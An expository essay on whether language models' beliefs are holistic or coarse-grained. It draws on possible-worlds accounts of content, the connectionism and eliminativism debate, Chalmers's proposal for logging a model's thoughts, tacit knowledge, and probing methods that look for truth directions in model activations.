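# Holistic and coarse-grained belief content in language models

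## What are holistic and coarse-grained beliefs?

A belief is a state of taking something to be so. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six will hurry there at a quarter to six, say "six" when a neighbour asks when it closes, and be puzzled to find the lights on at seven. People usually describe beliefs one at a time, each in its own sentence, and much of the philosophy of mind has done the same. On the usual account, a belief relates a believer to a proposition, which is a claim about the world that is true or false. Desire, hope and fear also relate people to propositions, so philosophers call all four propositional attitudes.

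Another tradition treats belief content as holistic, meaning that it belongs primarily to a believer's overall picture of how things are. Single beliefs are features of that picture, so "she believes that the shop closes at six" describes one feature of it. Philosophers in this tradition often treat content as coarse-grained as well, which means that two differently worded sentences express the same belief if they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

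Both ideas matter for attempts to find out what a language model believes. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text from very large amounts of it, and researchers with access to one can inspect every number inside it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that they aim for thought logging, which would list a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change, with one entry per proposition. He concedes that a full list may be infinite, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He also allows for states that can be accurate or inaccurate without being structured like a sentence, such as a mouse's map-like representation of places. Whether a list of sentences is the right way to represent a model's beliefs depends on what belief content is.

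### Propositions as sets of possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things might be, with every fact settled and no contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes the received view, on which propositions are sets of such worlds. The proposition that it is raining in Lisbon is the set of all worlds in which it is raining there. Logic can then be expressed in terms of sets. "P and Q" is the overlap of the P-worlds and the Q-worlds, and P entails Q when every P-world is also a Q-world.

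A belief state is also a set of worlds, the ones the believer has not ruled out. Robert Stalnaker defended this view in *Inquiry* (1984). The blog post *Content as Possible Worlds* (2008) reproduces the central passage, in which he writes that "individual beliefs are properties of such a belief state". To believe that it is raining in Lisbon is to be in a state that contains no world where Lisbon is dry. Stalnaker admits that this makes belief look like an absence.

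Describing belief by the possibilities it leaves out helps explain how people take for granted countless things they have never thought about, sometimes only because they have never thought about them. Stalnaker's example is a person stuck on a riddle because one possibility is missing from the worlds she has in view. Often she only needs to notice that possibility to see that it is the answer. His other example is a child who says that his daddy is a doctor. The child can correctly sort a small range of possibilities (Daddy at the hospital, Daddy driving a bus) but not those outside it, and the range grows as he learns more about doctors. Such half-understanding is harder to explain on a theory that says the child either has the sentence in his head or lacks it. *Content as Possible Worlds* ends by asking whether a theory without possible worlds could handle both cases equally well. Perhaps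 it could, since a defender of stored sentences may say that people work out the taken-for-granted beliefs on demand.

David Lewis, the other main source of the view, preferred a graded version, which replaces the set of open worlds with a single probability distribution over worlds. A believer's credence in a proposition, meaning her confidence in it, is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis wrote, "The contentful unit is the entire system of beliefs and desires." He left open whether the system divides into smaller units with contents of their own. He also held that someone might know everything about the world and still not know which person in it she is, so strictly the content of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to herself, such as being in a rainy city. Sets of worlds are close enough for most purposes.

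### The price of coarse grain

Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so "Two and two make four" and the hardest theorem in number theory have the same content, the set of all worlds. Because every belief state lies inside that set, every believer believes every theorem. A false mathematical claim holds in no world, so nobody with a coherent belief state could believe one. Whoever believes P also believes everything that P entails, however long the proof. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Names add a further problem. Stalnaker holds that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses, which gives "Mark Twain is a writer" the same content as "Samuel Clemens is a writer".

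Stalnaker replies that belief reports are sometimes about words. A student who doubts a theorem doubts whether a certain string of symbols expresses a truth. That is an ordinary question about the world, and its answer could have been different.

Lewis gave a different answer, which Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* pieces together from Lewis's papers and letters. Lewis compared contents to the numbers on a thermometer. Physicists index temperatures with numbers because relations among the numbers mirror relations among the temperatures, and nobody supposes that a warm object represents the number 30. Theorists likewise index belief states with contents, and more than one indexing scheme is useful. A coarse-grained scheme tracks what the states do, while ordinary belief sentences use a finer and messier one. If Karl watches a figure sneak through the shadows, and the figure is Bernard,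 people may say that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking about, although only the belief that *someone in front of him* is sneaking about guides his behaviour. Lewis also didn't think that real people carry a full probability distribution in their heads, but he thought that someone who did would behave much like the rest of us, apart from a "supernatural prowess at logic and mathematics".

Coarse-grained accounts of belief have trouble explaining why people act differently after working something out. A cook who scales a recipe from four guests to thirty goes to the shop with a new list, though it is hard to name a possible world that the multiplication ruled out. If beliefs explain actions and her beliefs did not change, nothing explains the new list. Stalnaker can reply that she learned which numeral names the total, but this reply becomes less plausible when every sum needs it. The coarse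 description loses little when beliefs concern the layout of a city or who holds which office, but it loses nearly everything of interest about proofs and calculations. An account of what a language model believes about mathematics will therefore need finer-grained content.

### Four claims that sound alike

People who call belief coarse or holistic may have any of four claims in mind.

One claim is that sentences true in the same possible worlds have the same content. This is what "coarse-grained" strictly means, and it implies nothing about how a brain or a network is built.

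A belief state may also have low resolution, meaning that it addresses some questions and does not represent others at all. Seth Yalcin models this with a partition, which divides the space of worlds into cells. The believer distinguishes between cells but ignores differences within them. Three yes/no questions give at most eight cells, and each further question can double the number, so high resolution takes a lot of storage. Low resolution is different from being unsure. Someone unsure whether a shop is open distinguishes worlds where it is open from worlds where it is shut, and treats both as possible. Someone who has never heard of the shop does not distinguish between those worlds, though either person may answer "I don't know" when asked. Low resolution is also different from coarse grain, since Lewis's probability distributions are coarse-grained but have the highest possible resolution.

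Another claim is that a single vehicle, meaning a physical or computational state that carries content, may carry many contents at once, as a map does, without a separate part for each.

The remaining claim is about attribution. When an observer credits someone with a belief, what makes the attribution right may be the whole pattern of that person's dispositions, meaning what she would say and do across many circumstances, rather than any one of them. (What a belief leads someone to do depends on what she wants, which is part of the reason.)

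These claims are independent. A clerk who kept each of his beliefs on a separate index card could still have coarse-grained beliefs, as long as cards with equivalent sentences counted as the same belief. And if researchers found that a single pattern of activity in a network carried a dozen facts, this would show something about how the network stores those facts, but not whether equivalent sentences have the same content.

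Mental holism is a different doctrine with a similar name. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, defines it as the view that the identity of a belief's content depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. On that view separate beliefs exist, but a change in one may alter what the others mean, and two people with different theories of the world may share no beliefs. The possible-worlds view has no such consequence. It takes the whole belief state as basic, but people in very different states can still share a belief. The content of "it is raining in Lisbon" is the same set of worlds for a meteorologist and for a child, and both believe it if neither leaves open a world where Lisbon is dry.

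### Two facts, seven belief states

A belief state can contain more than the answers to separate questions, as a small example shows. Let p be "the museum is open" and q be "the trains are running". There are four possible worlds: both are true, only p is true, only q is true, or neither is true. A belief state is any nonempty set of these worlds, so there are fifteen possible belief states.

Suppose a questioner asks about p and then about q, and the system answers "unsure" each time. Its belief state must include a world where the museum is open and one where it is shut, and a world with trains and one without. Seven of the fifteen belief states meet these conditions.

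| Worlds left open | What the system takes to be so |
|---|---|
| both, neither | the museum is open exactly when the trains run |
| only p, only q | exactly one of the two holds |
| both, only p, only q | at least one holds |
| only p, only q, neither | they do not both hold |
| both, only q, neither | if the museum is open, the trains are running |
| both, only p, neither | if the trains are running, the museum is open |
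| all four | nothing about either |

Any other pair of answers would have identified a single state, but two "unsure" answers leave open how the two facts are related.

Graded beliefs have the same gap. Suppose the system gives p and q a probability of 0.5 each, and let x be the probability of "p and q". Then "p without q" and "q without p" each have probability 0.5 − x, and "neither" has probability x, because the four must add up to 1. Since no probability is negative, x can be anything from 0 to 0.5. At 0 the system is certain that a visit by train is impossible today, at 0.25 it treats the museum and the trains as unrelated, and at 0.5 it is certain that p and q are either both true or both false. The gap grows quickly with the number of facts. Ten yes/no facts make 1,024 worlds, and a distribution over those worlds has 1,023 independent numbers, but ten separate answers supply only ten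 of them.

So no single answer fixes the belief state, and in this case neither do the answers to both separate questions. Further answers can fix it, though. A questioner who also asks for the probability of "both" learns x, and x determines the rest. In the all-or-nothing version, she can ask of each of the four combinations whether the system rules it out. In either version, she has to assume that the answers are sincere and that one belief state lies behind all of them. The first two answers left the belief state underdetermined, because the available evidence fitted several incompatible attributions of belief. Indeterminacy is a much stronger claim, that no fact makes one attribution the right one, however much evidence anyone gathers. To establish it, someone would have to produce rival attributions that fit every relevant fact. Lewis thought that indeterminacy, where it arises, is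 often shallow. It may be unsettled whether a person loves someone, but settled that she is in a particular equivocal state that neither simple description fits.

### What makes an attribution of belief true

Which facts are relevant depends on what belief is, and theories of belief fall into three main families. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content, often a sentence-like one, that plays the right role in the system. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites an estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind are probably representationalists. Dispositionalists identify a belief with a suitable set of dispositions. Stalnaker, for example, holds that someone believes P if she is disposed to do what would generally get her what she wants, supposing that P and her other beliefs were true. Some dispositionalists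 also require dispositions to have conscious experiences, which makes it harder for a machine to qualify as having beliefs. Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs when an interpreter can make rational sense of its behaviour by ascribing them. Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn; the same goes for what the speaker believes". Lewis held an intermediate view. He took the whole system of beliefs and desires to be a real inner state that causes behaviour, and he assigned it whatever content makes best sense of the behaviour it typically causes.

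Interpretationists and representationalists disagree about what follows when two belief attributions both fit everything a system would do in any circumstance. For an interpretationist like Davidson, who allows the interpreter only behaviour as evidence, no further fact makes one of them correct, so the content is indeterminate. A representationalist will say that behaviour underdetermines the content and will want to examine the system's internal states.

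### Looking inside a network

Some artificial systems are easy to look inside. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the "language agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023, characters in a simulated town who each have a file of plain English sentences recording what they have observed. A sentence in the file is a good candidate for a belief, and anyone can read it. The language model that drives such an agent contains two kinds of numbers rather than a file of sentences.

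A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in earlier layers. The weights are the parameters that determine how much each of those earlier numbers affects the result. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same across conversations. The activations are the numbers that the units compute, and they change with the input.

Chalmers applies an old distinction to a network's weights and activations. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. This is a standing belief, and in a network the weights would carry it. Actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia is an event at a particular time, and activations would carry it. A model's picture of the world during a conversation presumably draws on both what training left in the weights and what the text so far has added, such as the news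 that the museum closed early today.

Researchers have two main tools for connecting these numbers with content. A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a chosen property from the activations. To find out whether part of an image network represents cats, researchers record its activity for many pictures with and without cats and train the probe to tell the two sets of recordings apart. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about cats, though the network may not use it. An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations or the weights and observe what changes downstream. If amplifying one pattern makes a system talk about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. Chalmers links the tools to two principles in the philosophy of content, that a state represents what it carries information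 about and that it represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. He reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone. The information principle works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often allows several interpretations.

Standard probing has another limit, which the museum and train examples illustrate. Researchers must choose each proposition in advance and train a separate probe for it. If a probe for p and a probe for q each give a probability of 0.5, x could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, just as it could after the questioner heard "unsure" twice. To find x, researchers would have to think of the combination and train a third probe for it.

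## Must separate beliefs have separate internal states?

Training a separate probe for each proposition makes most sense if a network has a separate internal state for each belief. Philosophers debated whether networks work that way well before today's language models existed, in discussions of connectionism, an approach that models the mind as a neural network. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) described connectionist models whose numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Stich replied in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that if such models succeeded across enough of psychology, the consequences would be more revolutionary than Smolensky had suggested.

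Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave the full argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that if networks of a certain kind are the right models of human memory, then beliefs, like phlogiston (the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things), do not exist. This conclusion is called eliminativism about beliefs. They took no position on whether the networks are the right models, and noted that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs may treat the argument as a case against the networks.

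### Henry's keys and Clouseau's butler

The argument starts from a supposedly common-sense view of beliefs, which Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one while the others stay the same. They are also semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content and people explain one another by citing it. Finally, they are causally active: they help produce other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour.

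Discreteness can be illustrated by a man, Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This is not odd on the common-sense view of belief, even though Henry could never have had that belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators.

An example about Inspector Clouseau illustrates causal activity. The butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, and he does. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about which belief he used. For example, he may have thought only of the train, without using his long-standing belief about the hotel.

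Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, changes Henry's case to an unplugged telephone and points out that if Henry has forgotten unplugging it, he has also forgotten that nobody can ring him. So people probably gain and lose beliefs in small clusters rather than one at a time. The possible-worlds view requires this, because someone who stops believing P also stops believing everything that entails P. The argument still holds, since a small cluster is much less than a whole picture of the world.

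### Sixteen sentences in one network

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to show what a memory without propositional modularity would look like. The network sorted sixteen short sentences into true and false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". They coded each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, and fed it to sixteen input units. These connected to four hidden units, which connected to a single output unit, making 68 connections in all. They trained the network with back propagation, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error in the output, and stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

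The trained network generalized to sentences that were not in its training data. It gave a high output for "Cats have legs" and a low one for "Cats have scales".

Network A processes every sentence through the same four hidden units, and each weight affects the output for many sentences, so no single part of the network stores the information that dogs have fur. A semantic network, an older kind of memory model, is a diagram of labelled nodes and links. Each remembered proposition has its own node, so a researcher can delete that node without touching the rest, or check whether a particular search through the diagram reached it. Ramsey and colleagues say it makes no sense to ask whether Network A used a particular proposition in a computation.

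Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's throughout, and none of the differences could be singled out as the added belief. However, Network B seems to have been a fresh network rather than Network A with further training. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even after identical training, so the comparison does not isolate what one new belief does to an existing network. It does support another of their points. People ordinarily regard everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that matters to psychology. Indefinitely many networks could store that information, and Ramsey and colleagues thought that a connectionist would find nothing these networks had in common except that they stored it.

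Egan sets the argument out in numbered steps, which come to roughly this:

1. In a network like A, no separate part or state represents any single proposition.
2. So the representation of a single proposition cannot play a causal role of its own in what the network computes.
3. Common sense says that particular beliefs do play such roles, as one of Clouseau's did.
4. So if the best models of human memory are networks like A, common sense is wrong about belief.

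Concluding from this that beliefs do not exist takes a further step, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs, as common sense describes them, are too different from anything in Network A to be identified with it. They admit that how much difference is too much is a judgement call.

### Shared weights, separate effects

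Critics raised several objections to the argument. One objection to Step 1 is that the network might contain a discrete code that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the addresses could still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument.

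They reject two candidates for the internal state that is a belief. The first is the pattern of activity that "Dogs have fur" produces across the four hidden units. They reject it because a belief lasts for years while its owner thinks about other things, whereas the pattern lasts only while the sentence is at the input. The second is the network's disposition to produce that pattern when the sentence arrives. Dispositions do last, but the same weights underlie all of them, so there seems to be no fact about whether one disposition played a part in Clouseau's inference while another did not.

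Egan answers that standing and active beliefs can be different sorts of state, with standing beliefs in the weights and active beliefs in the activations. Clouseau's belief about the train would then be active when he drew his conclusion, and his belief about the hotel would exist only in the weights. Network A handles one sentence at a time and never infers one thing from another, so it cannot model Clouseau or show whether Egan's answer works.

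Her main objection is that step 2 does not follow from step 1, because a representation can be spread over many units and still have effects. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as one thing with one effect, and it would still cause the disease even if its molecules formed no natural unit in biochemistry. Likewise, a belief may be a single cause in psychology without being a single item in the theory of networks. The comparison is a convincing reply to anyone who expects psychology and network theory to match neatly, but it is less convincing when beliefs overlap in the network. The gene occupies its own stretch of a chromosome, while in Network A the weights that store one fact also store the other fifteen.

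In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) take the argument to assume that when the nodes and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They offer a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

A system can store two quantities in the same weights and still change one without changing the other. Suppose it has to store *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 in two weights. It sets the first weight to *a* + *b*, which is 4, and the second to *a* − *b*, which is 2. A query that adds the weights gets 2*a*, which is 6, and a query that subtracts the second from the first gets 2*b*, which is 2. Each query depends on only one quantity, even though each weight depends on both. To change *b* to 5, the system resets the weights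 to 8 and −2. Their sum is still 6, so *a* has not changed.

A defender of the original argument can reply that nothing in such cases is both separable and spread out. The sum of the weights is a discrete quantity, even though each individual weight contributes to more than one quantity. That seems right, but it does little to support the argument. If sums and differences of weights count as states, Network A may contain discrete states too, and the fact that each weight serves many sentences is not enough to establish step 1. Someone would have to look for combinations of weights or activations that work separately. The number of such combinations is also limited. Two weights can hold only two independent quantities, so if a system stores a third, changing one will disturb another.

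### Does common sense care how beliefs are stored?

Other critics deny that common sense has any view about how beliefs are stored. Egan defends a view she calls minimalism, on which people treat beliefs as inner causes but have no opinion about how those causes are built. She argues that they treat beliefs as causes because "she quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" has the same kind of "because" as "the fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". Her best evidence that they have no opinion about how the causes are built comes from children, who can explain other people's behavior by their beliefs and desires by about the age of six. Nothing suggests that by then they think every cause must have its own separate mechanism. On this reading, very little could refute common sense. Egan's example of something that could is a population of robots that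 behave just like people but have no beliefs, because Martian scientists work their limbs by remote control and nothing inside them plays the part of a belief.

Bogdan (2015) also denies that common sense commits us to a definite mental architecture, but for a different reason. He sees everyday talk about minds as a social practice by which people gather, use and share information about one another, not as an early attempt at a science of the mind.

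In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark suggests that the only vehicle of a belief may be the whole organism. He discusses a small network that sorts mines from rocks. Few people would say that it really believes it has found a mine, because it can do so little else. They would have the same doubt about a program made of explicit rules that could only sort mines from rocks, so the network's lack of inner sentences is not the reason. A creature that really knew about mines would have a wide range of skills, and Clark expects those skills to come from many subsystems that each handle some unobvious part of the task. He cites brain damage, which can remove strangely specific abilities and leave others intact. On this view, to say that someone believes something is to comment on everything she can do.

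Clark's view handles Henry's case well, because Henry's forgetting shows up as a change in what he would do and say about his keys. Clouseau's case is harder, because his web of skills includes knowledge about both the hotel and the train, and describing the web does not reveal which he used. Asking what he would have concluded without knowing about the train does not help either, since he would have reached the same conclusion from the hotel. The answer has to come from what happened inside him at the time. So common sense seems to require something of his internal processes, but less than Ramsey and colleagues claimed. The process has to differ depending on which belief he relies on, but the two beliefs do not have to be stored in different places.

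### Beliefs as a map

Suppose that a walker's beliefs about a district take the form of a map. The mill is 30 kilometres east of the harbour and the abbey is 40 kilometres north of the harbour, so by Pythagoras the abbey is 50 kilometres from the mill. When she learns that the abbey is 72 kilometres north of the harbour, she moves one dot on the map. This also changes the distance from the abbey to the mill from 50 to 78 kilometres, without her giving it any thought. She had believed that the abbey was 50 kilometres from the mill, but no separate part of the map corresponded to that belief.

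The twenty places on the map have 190 distances between pairs, all fixed by forty coordinates. Moving one place can change nineteen distances at once. If the distances were kept on 190 separate cards, someone would have to find and correct those nineteen, and the cards would contradict one another until the last was corrected. The map cannot contain such contradictions. For example, no flat map can place the harbour 30 kilometres from the mill, the mill 50 from the abbey, and the abbey 200 from the harbour.

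A map has separate parts, but they do not match the separate beliefs that people would report. The abbey's position on the map may have affected the walker's choice of route while the lighthouse's position did not. But we cannot sensibly ask whether her choice depended on her belief about the distance from the mill to the abbey as opposed to her beliefs about where the two places are. Lewis left open whether a belief system has smaller parts with contents of their own. A map has some, so a belief state can be holistic to a degree.

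Many beliefs are hard to put on a map. Negation is difficult because a blank patch may mean that there is no village there or that nobody has surveyed the area, and the map needs an extra convention to tell these apart. Disjunction is harder, because someone may know that the abbey is on the north or south bank without knowing which, but a dot has to go on one or the other. It is also unclear where to put abstract beliefs, such as that inflation erodes savings or that most rules have exceptions.

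Defenders of maps can reply that a stack of maps, one for each possibility still open, represents uncertainty. This is close to the set of possible worlds that Stalnaker uses. The stack describes content well, but physically keeping it in someone's head would take a lot of storage, because each further either/or question doubles the number of maps, while a list of sentences grows by only one. Defenders can also add symbols for "not", "or" and "usually", or use diagrams such as family trees for subjects that are not spatial, but every added symbol makes the map more like a language. The map theory is most plausible for beliefs about places, times, sizes and family relations, where a change to one item has consequences for many others. A system could have maps for those subjects and something closer to sentences for the rest.

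### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers's programme for AI, which he calls propositional interpretability, aims to explain a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of its attitudes to propositions. The programme does not require the system to contain sentences, but its results would mostly take the form of sentences. Chalmers thinks finding a system's concepts is not enough. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, the model may be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Finding the proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

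In Chalmers's example of a thought log, a chess-playing system has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. Chalmers also describes an extension, reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. The argument about Clouseau matters for this extension because a log of his reasons would have to include either the hotel belief or the train belief and leave out the other. This would be possible only if the two beliefs had distinguishable effects on that occasion. A plain log would include both, since it only has to list what the system believes.

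Because there is no end to implied beliefs, a log must also be limited, and Chalmers suggests several ways to do this. Researchers could record only the judgements active at the time, but this would omit most of what a model has learned, which is inactive at any given moment. They could record the most significant attitudes, which would require a scale of significance. Or they could search the system for attitudes that meet some criterion, but this would miss any they hadn't thought to look for.

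Chalmers wants the log to include more than sentences. He counts the mouse's map of its surroundings as a "generalized propositional attitude", whose content theorists might specify as a set of possible worlds or as a spatial structure. He even includes a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and has another temperature as its goal. The walker's log could then hold the whole map in one entry instead of 190 entries about distances. Such entries are harder to read, though, and Chalmers allows that some contents may need a new notation.

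Existing methods do not yet produce a log. Chalmers sees some promise in sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations as a short list of active features chosen from millions. Many of these features seem to correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so a running list of them would be a start. But we cannot tell from a list containing "Australia" and "hot" whether the model represents Australia as hot. The reasoning a model writes out before answering does consist of whole propositions, but it is often wrong about why the model gave its answer and leaves out a great deal.

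A deeper objection is that a log of propositions can describe differently built networks in the same way. Two networks might both answer yes when asked whether p or q is true. The first has stored "p or q" and looks it up. The second has stored only p and infers "p or q" from it, using general-purpose machinery for "or". The log has the same entry for both, but they may behave differently in other situations. If p is erased, only the first network will still answer yes. The machinery for "or" will also handle thousands of new combinations that a lookup cannot. The log omits this difference, which researchers need to know about to predict what a network will do in a new situation.

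One could repair the log by counting an attitude only if the network can activate it with less than a fixed amount of computation. Critics of thought logging doubt that this is worth doing, since anyone who can measure the computation already has a description of the network's circuits and could use that instead. The reply is that this description does not yet answer the questions people most want to ask. Someone worried that a system is plotting against its users wants to know whether a certain statement about it is true, and nobody knows in general how to derive such a statement from the circuits. People describe their own and others' beliefs largely in propositions, so they will want at least some of the results in that form.

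This reply shows that propositions are useful to the reader of a log, but not that they are the network's natural units, and Chalmers does not claim that they are. He thinks a system can have attitudes without being built around them, and that an account of its algorithms will often predict its behaviour better. He also proposes recording the mechanism behind each entry, which would distinguish a network that looks up "p or q" from one that works it out. The annotated log would be more informative, but it would depend on the circuit analysis that the critics favour.

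### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for a description that stays closer to the mechanism. She adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it retrieves a stored rule or statement, as a program does when it consults a database. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may therefore conform equally well to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to one about the shape of pupils. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a structure inside it causes the behaviour that the rule describes, although the rule is not written down anywhere in it.

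Davies's main condition is causal systematicity. Suppose a network answers "Paris" to many differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower, and "Berlin" to many about the Brandenburg Gate. It is causally systematic if one inner mechanism produces all the Eiffel Tower answers and another produces all the Brandenburg Gate answers. A network that had memorised the answer to each prompt separately could give the same answers without meeting the condition. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of network by intervening on their mechanisms. Changing a shared mechanism will change the answer to every Eiffel Tower prompt, while changing one memorised pair will affect only one prompt.

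Davies also required the network's inputs and outputs to have meanings, which is easy for a system that processes words. He further required all inputs with a similar meaning to share some internal property that sends them to the same mechanism, and he thought that distributed networks fail this requirement. The word "coffee" produces slightly different activity in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern is common to every use of it. In later work Davies used a similar point to draw the eliminativist conclusion that if people's brains are distributed networks, people have no beliefs. Egan replied that the common-sense conception of belief includes no view about how people's concepts are realised, and so does not require one inner state to be at work in every thought about coffee.

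Budding relaxes the requirement instead. A language model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives words with similar meanings similar vectors. She argues that inputs do not need to share an identical property as long as their vectors are close enough for the model to process them in the same way. As evidence that they are, she cites experiments in which researchers edited a single fact inside a model and its answers to reworded prompts changed too. She calls this evidence preliminary. It is also indirect, since similar effects on the answers do not prove that one mechanism produced them.

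If Budding is right, language models are less like Network A than their size and complexity might suggest. She offers tacit knowledge as an alternative to explicit rules and to mere conformity, and it is compatible with fairly discrete beliefs. A mechanism that produces every answer about the Eiffel Tower's location, and that researchers can alter without changing the model's answer that the Brandenburg Gate is in Berlin, is close to the kind of belief that common sense attributes to Henry about his keys. It may still fall short of belief, because philosophers often expect a belief to be available for many purposes, while tacit knowledge tends to work only in particular tasks, as a speaker's grasp of grammar does in forming sentences. Budding notes this difference but does not take up the dispute over whether tacit knowledge counts as belief.

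Causal systematicity also leaves open whether the mechanism is more like a card or more like the dot for the abbey. Changing either would change the answers to every rewording of one question. Changing a card would affect only those answers, but moving a dot would also change the answers to questions about how far the tower is from other places, which river it stands near and which train to take to see it.

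## Can probes find a model's beliefs one at a time?

If a model stored each belief separately, a researcher would have to find each one before reading it. A truth probe would make that search unnecessary because it would separate true statements from false ones on any subject, rather than detect a single fact such as where the Eiffel Tower is. A researcher could then give the model any sentence and use the probe to tell whether the model takes it to be true. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such a probe can work.

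### How to train a truth probe

Researchers start with statements they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false), and feed them to the model one at a time. The model breaks each statement into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers usually take the list for a token at the end, which can reflect the whole statement. They choose a layer, record one list per statement and label it "true" or "false". The probe receives only these lists and labels.

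The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight of its own, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the list of activations and w is the list of the probe's weights. If there were only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1, the total would be 2.5 and p would be about 0.92. Training adjusts w until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and p rises as the activations move that way, so researchers call w a truth direction. They then test the probe on statements that were not used in training, preferably about another subject.

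A flexible enough classifier might find a pattern in any set of numbers. To rule this out, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and on a copy of it with random weights. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 1.0 on the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random copy, so the pattern came from the model's training.

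### The trouble with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained truth probes on OPT-6.7b using 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, companies and inventions. They trained each probe on five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on the larger LLaMA 30b. Their probes classified 69% to 88% of the statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

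Levinstein and Herrmann then put "not" into the test sentences. Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%. About half of the negated statements were true, so the probes did worse than guessing, which would have scored about 50%. They next added the affirmative versions of the same facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

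One candidate is association. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not a sentence contains "not". Close association therefore goes with truth in affirmative sentences about cities and with falsehood in negated ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that LLaMA-2-70B rated "France" the most probable country to follow the words "The city of Paris is not in".

### Consistency without labels

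Training on labels has another drawback, which is that researchers can only use statements whose truth they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search. For each yes/no question they wrote one statement that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". Exactly one of the two is true, though the method is not told which. They subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and did the same for the "no" statements, so that the difference in wording would not give the two groups away. Then they trained a probe to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

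loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "yes" and "no" statements. The first term is zero when they add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement 0.5, so the second term penalises it unless one probability is close to 0. A pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, a pair at 0.9 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and a pair at 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001.

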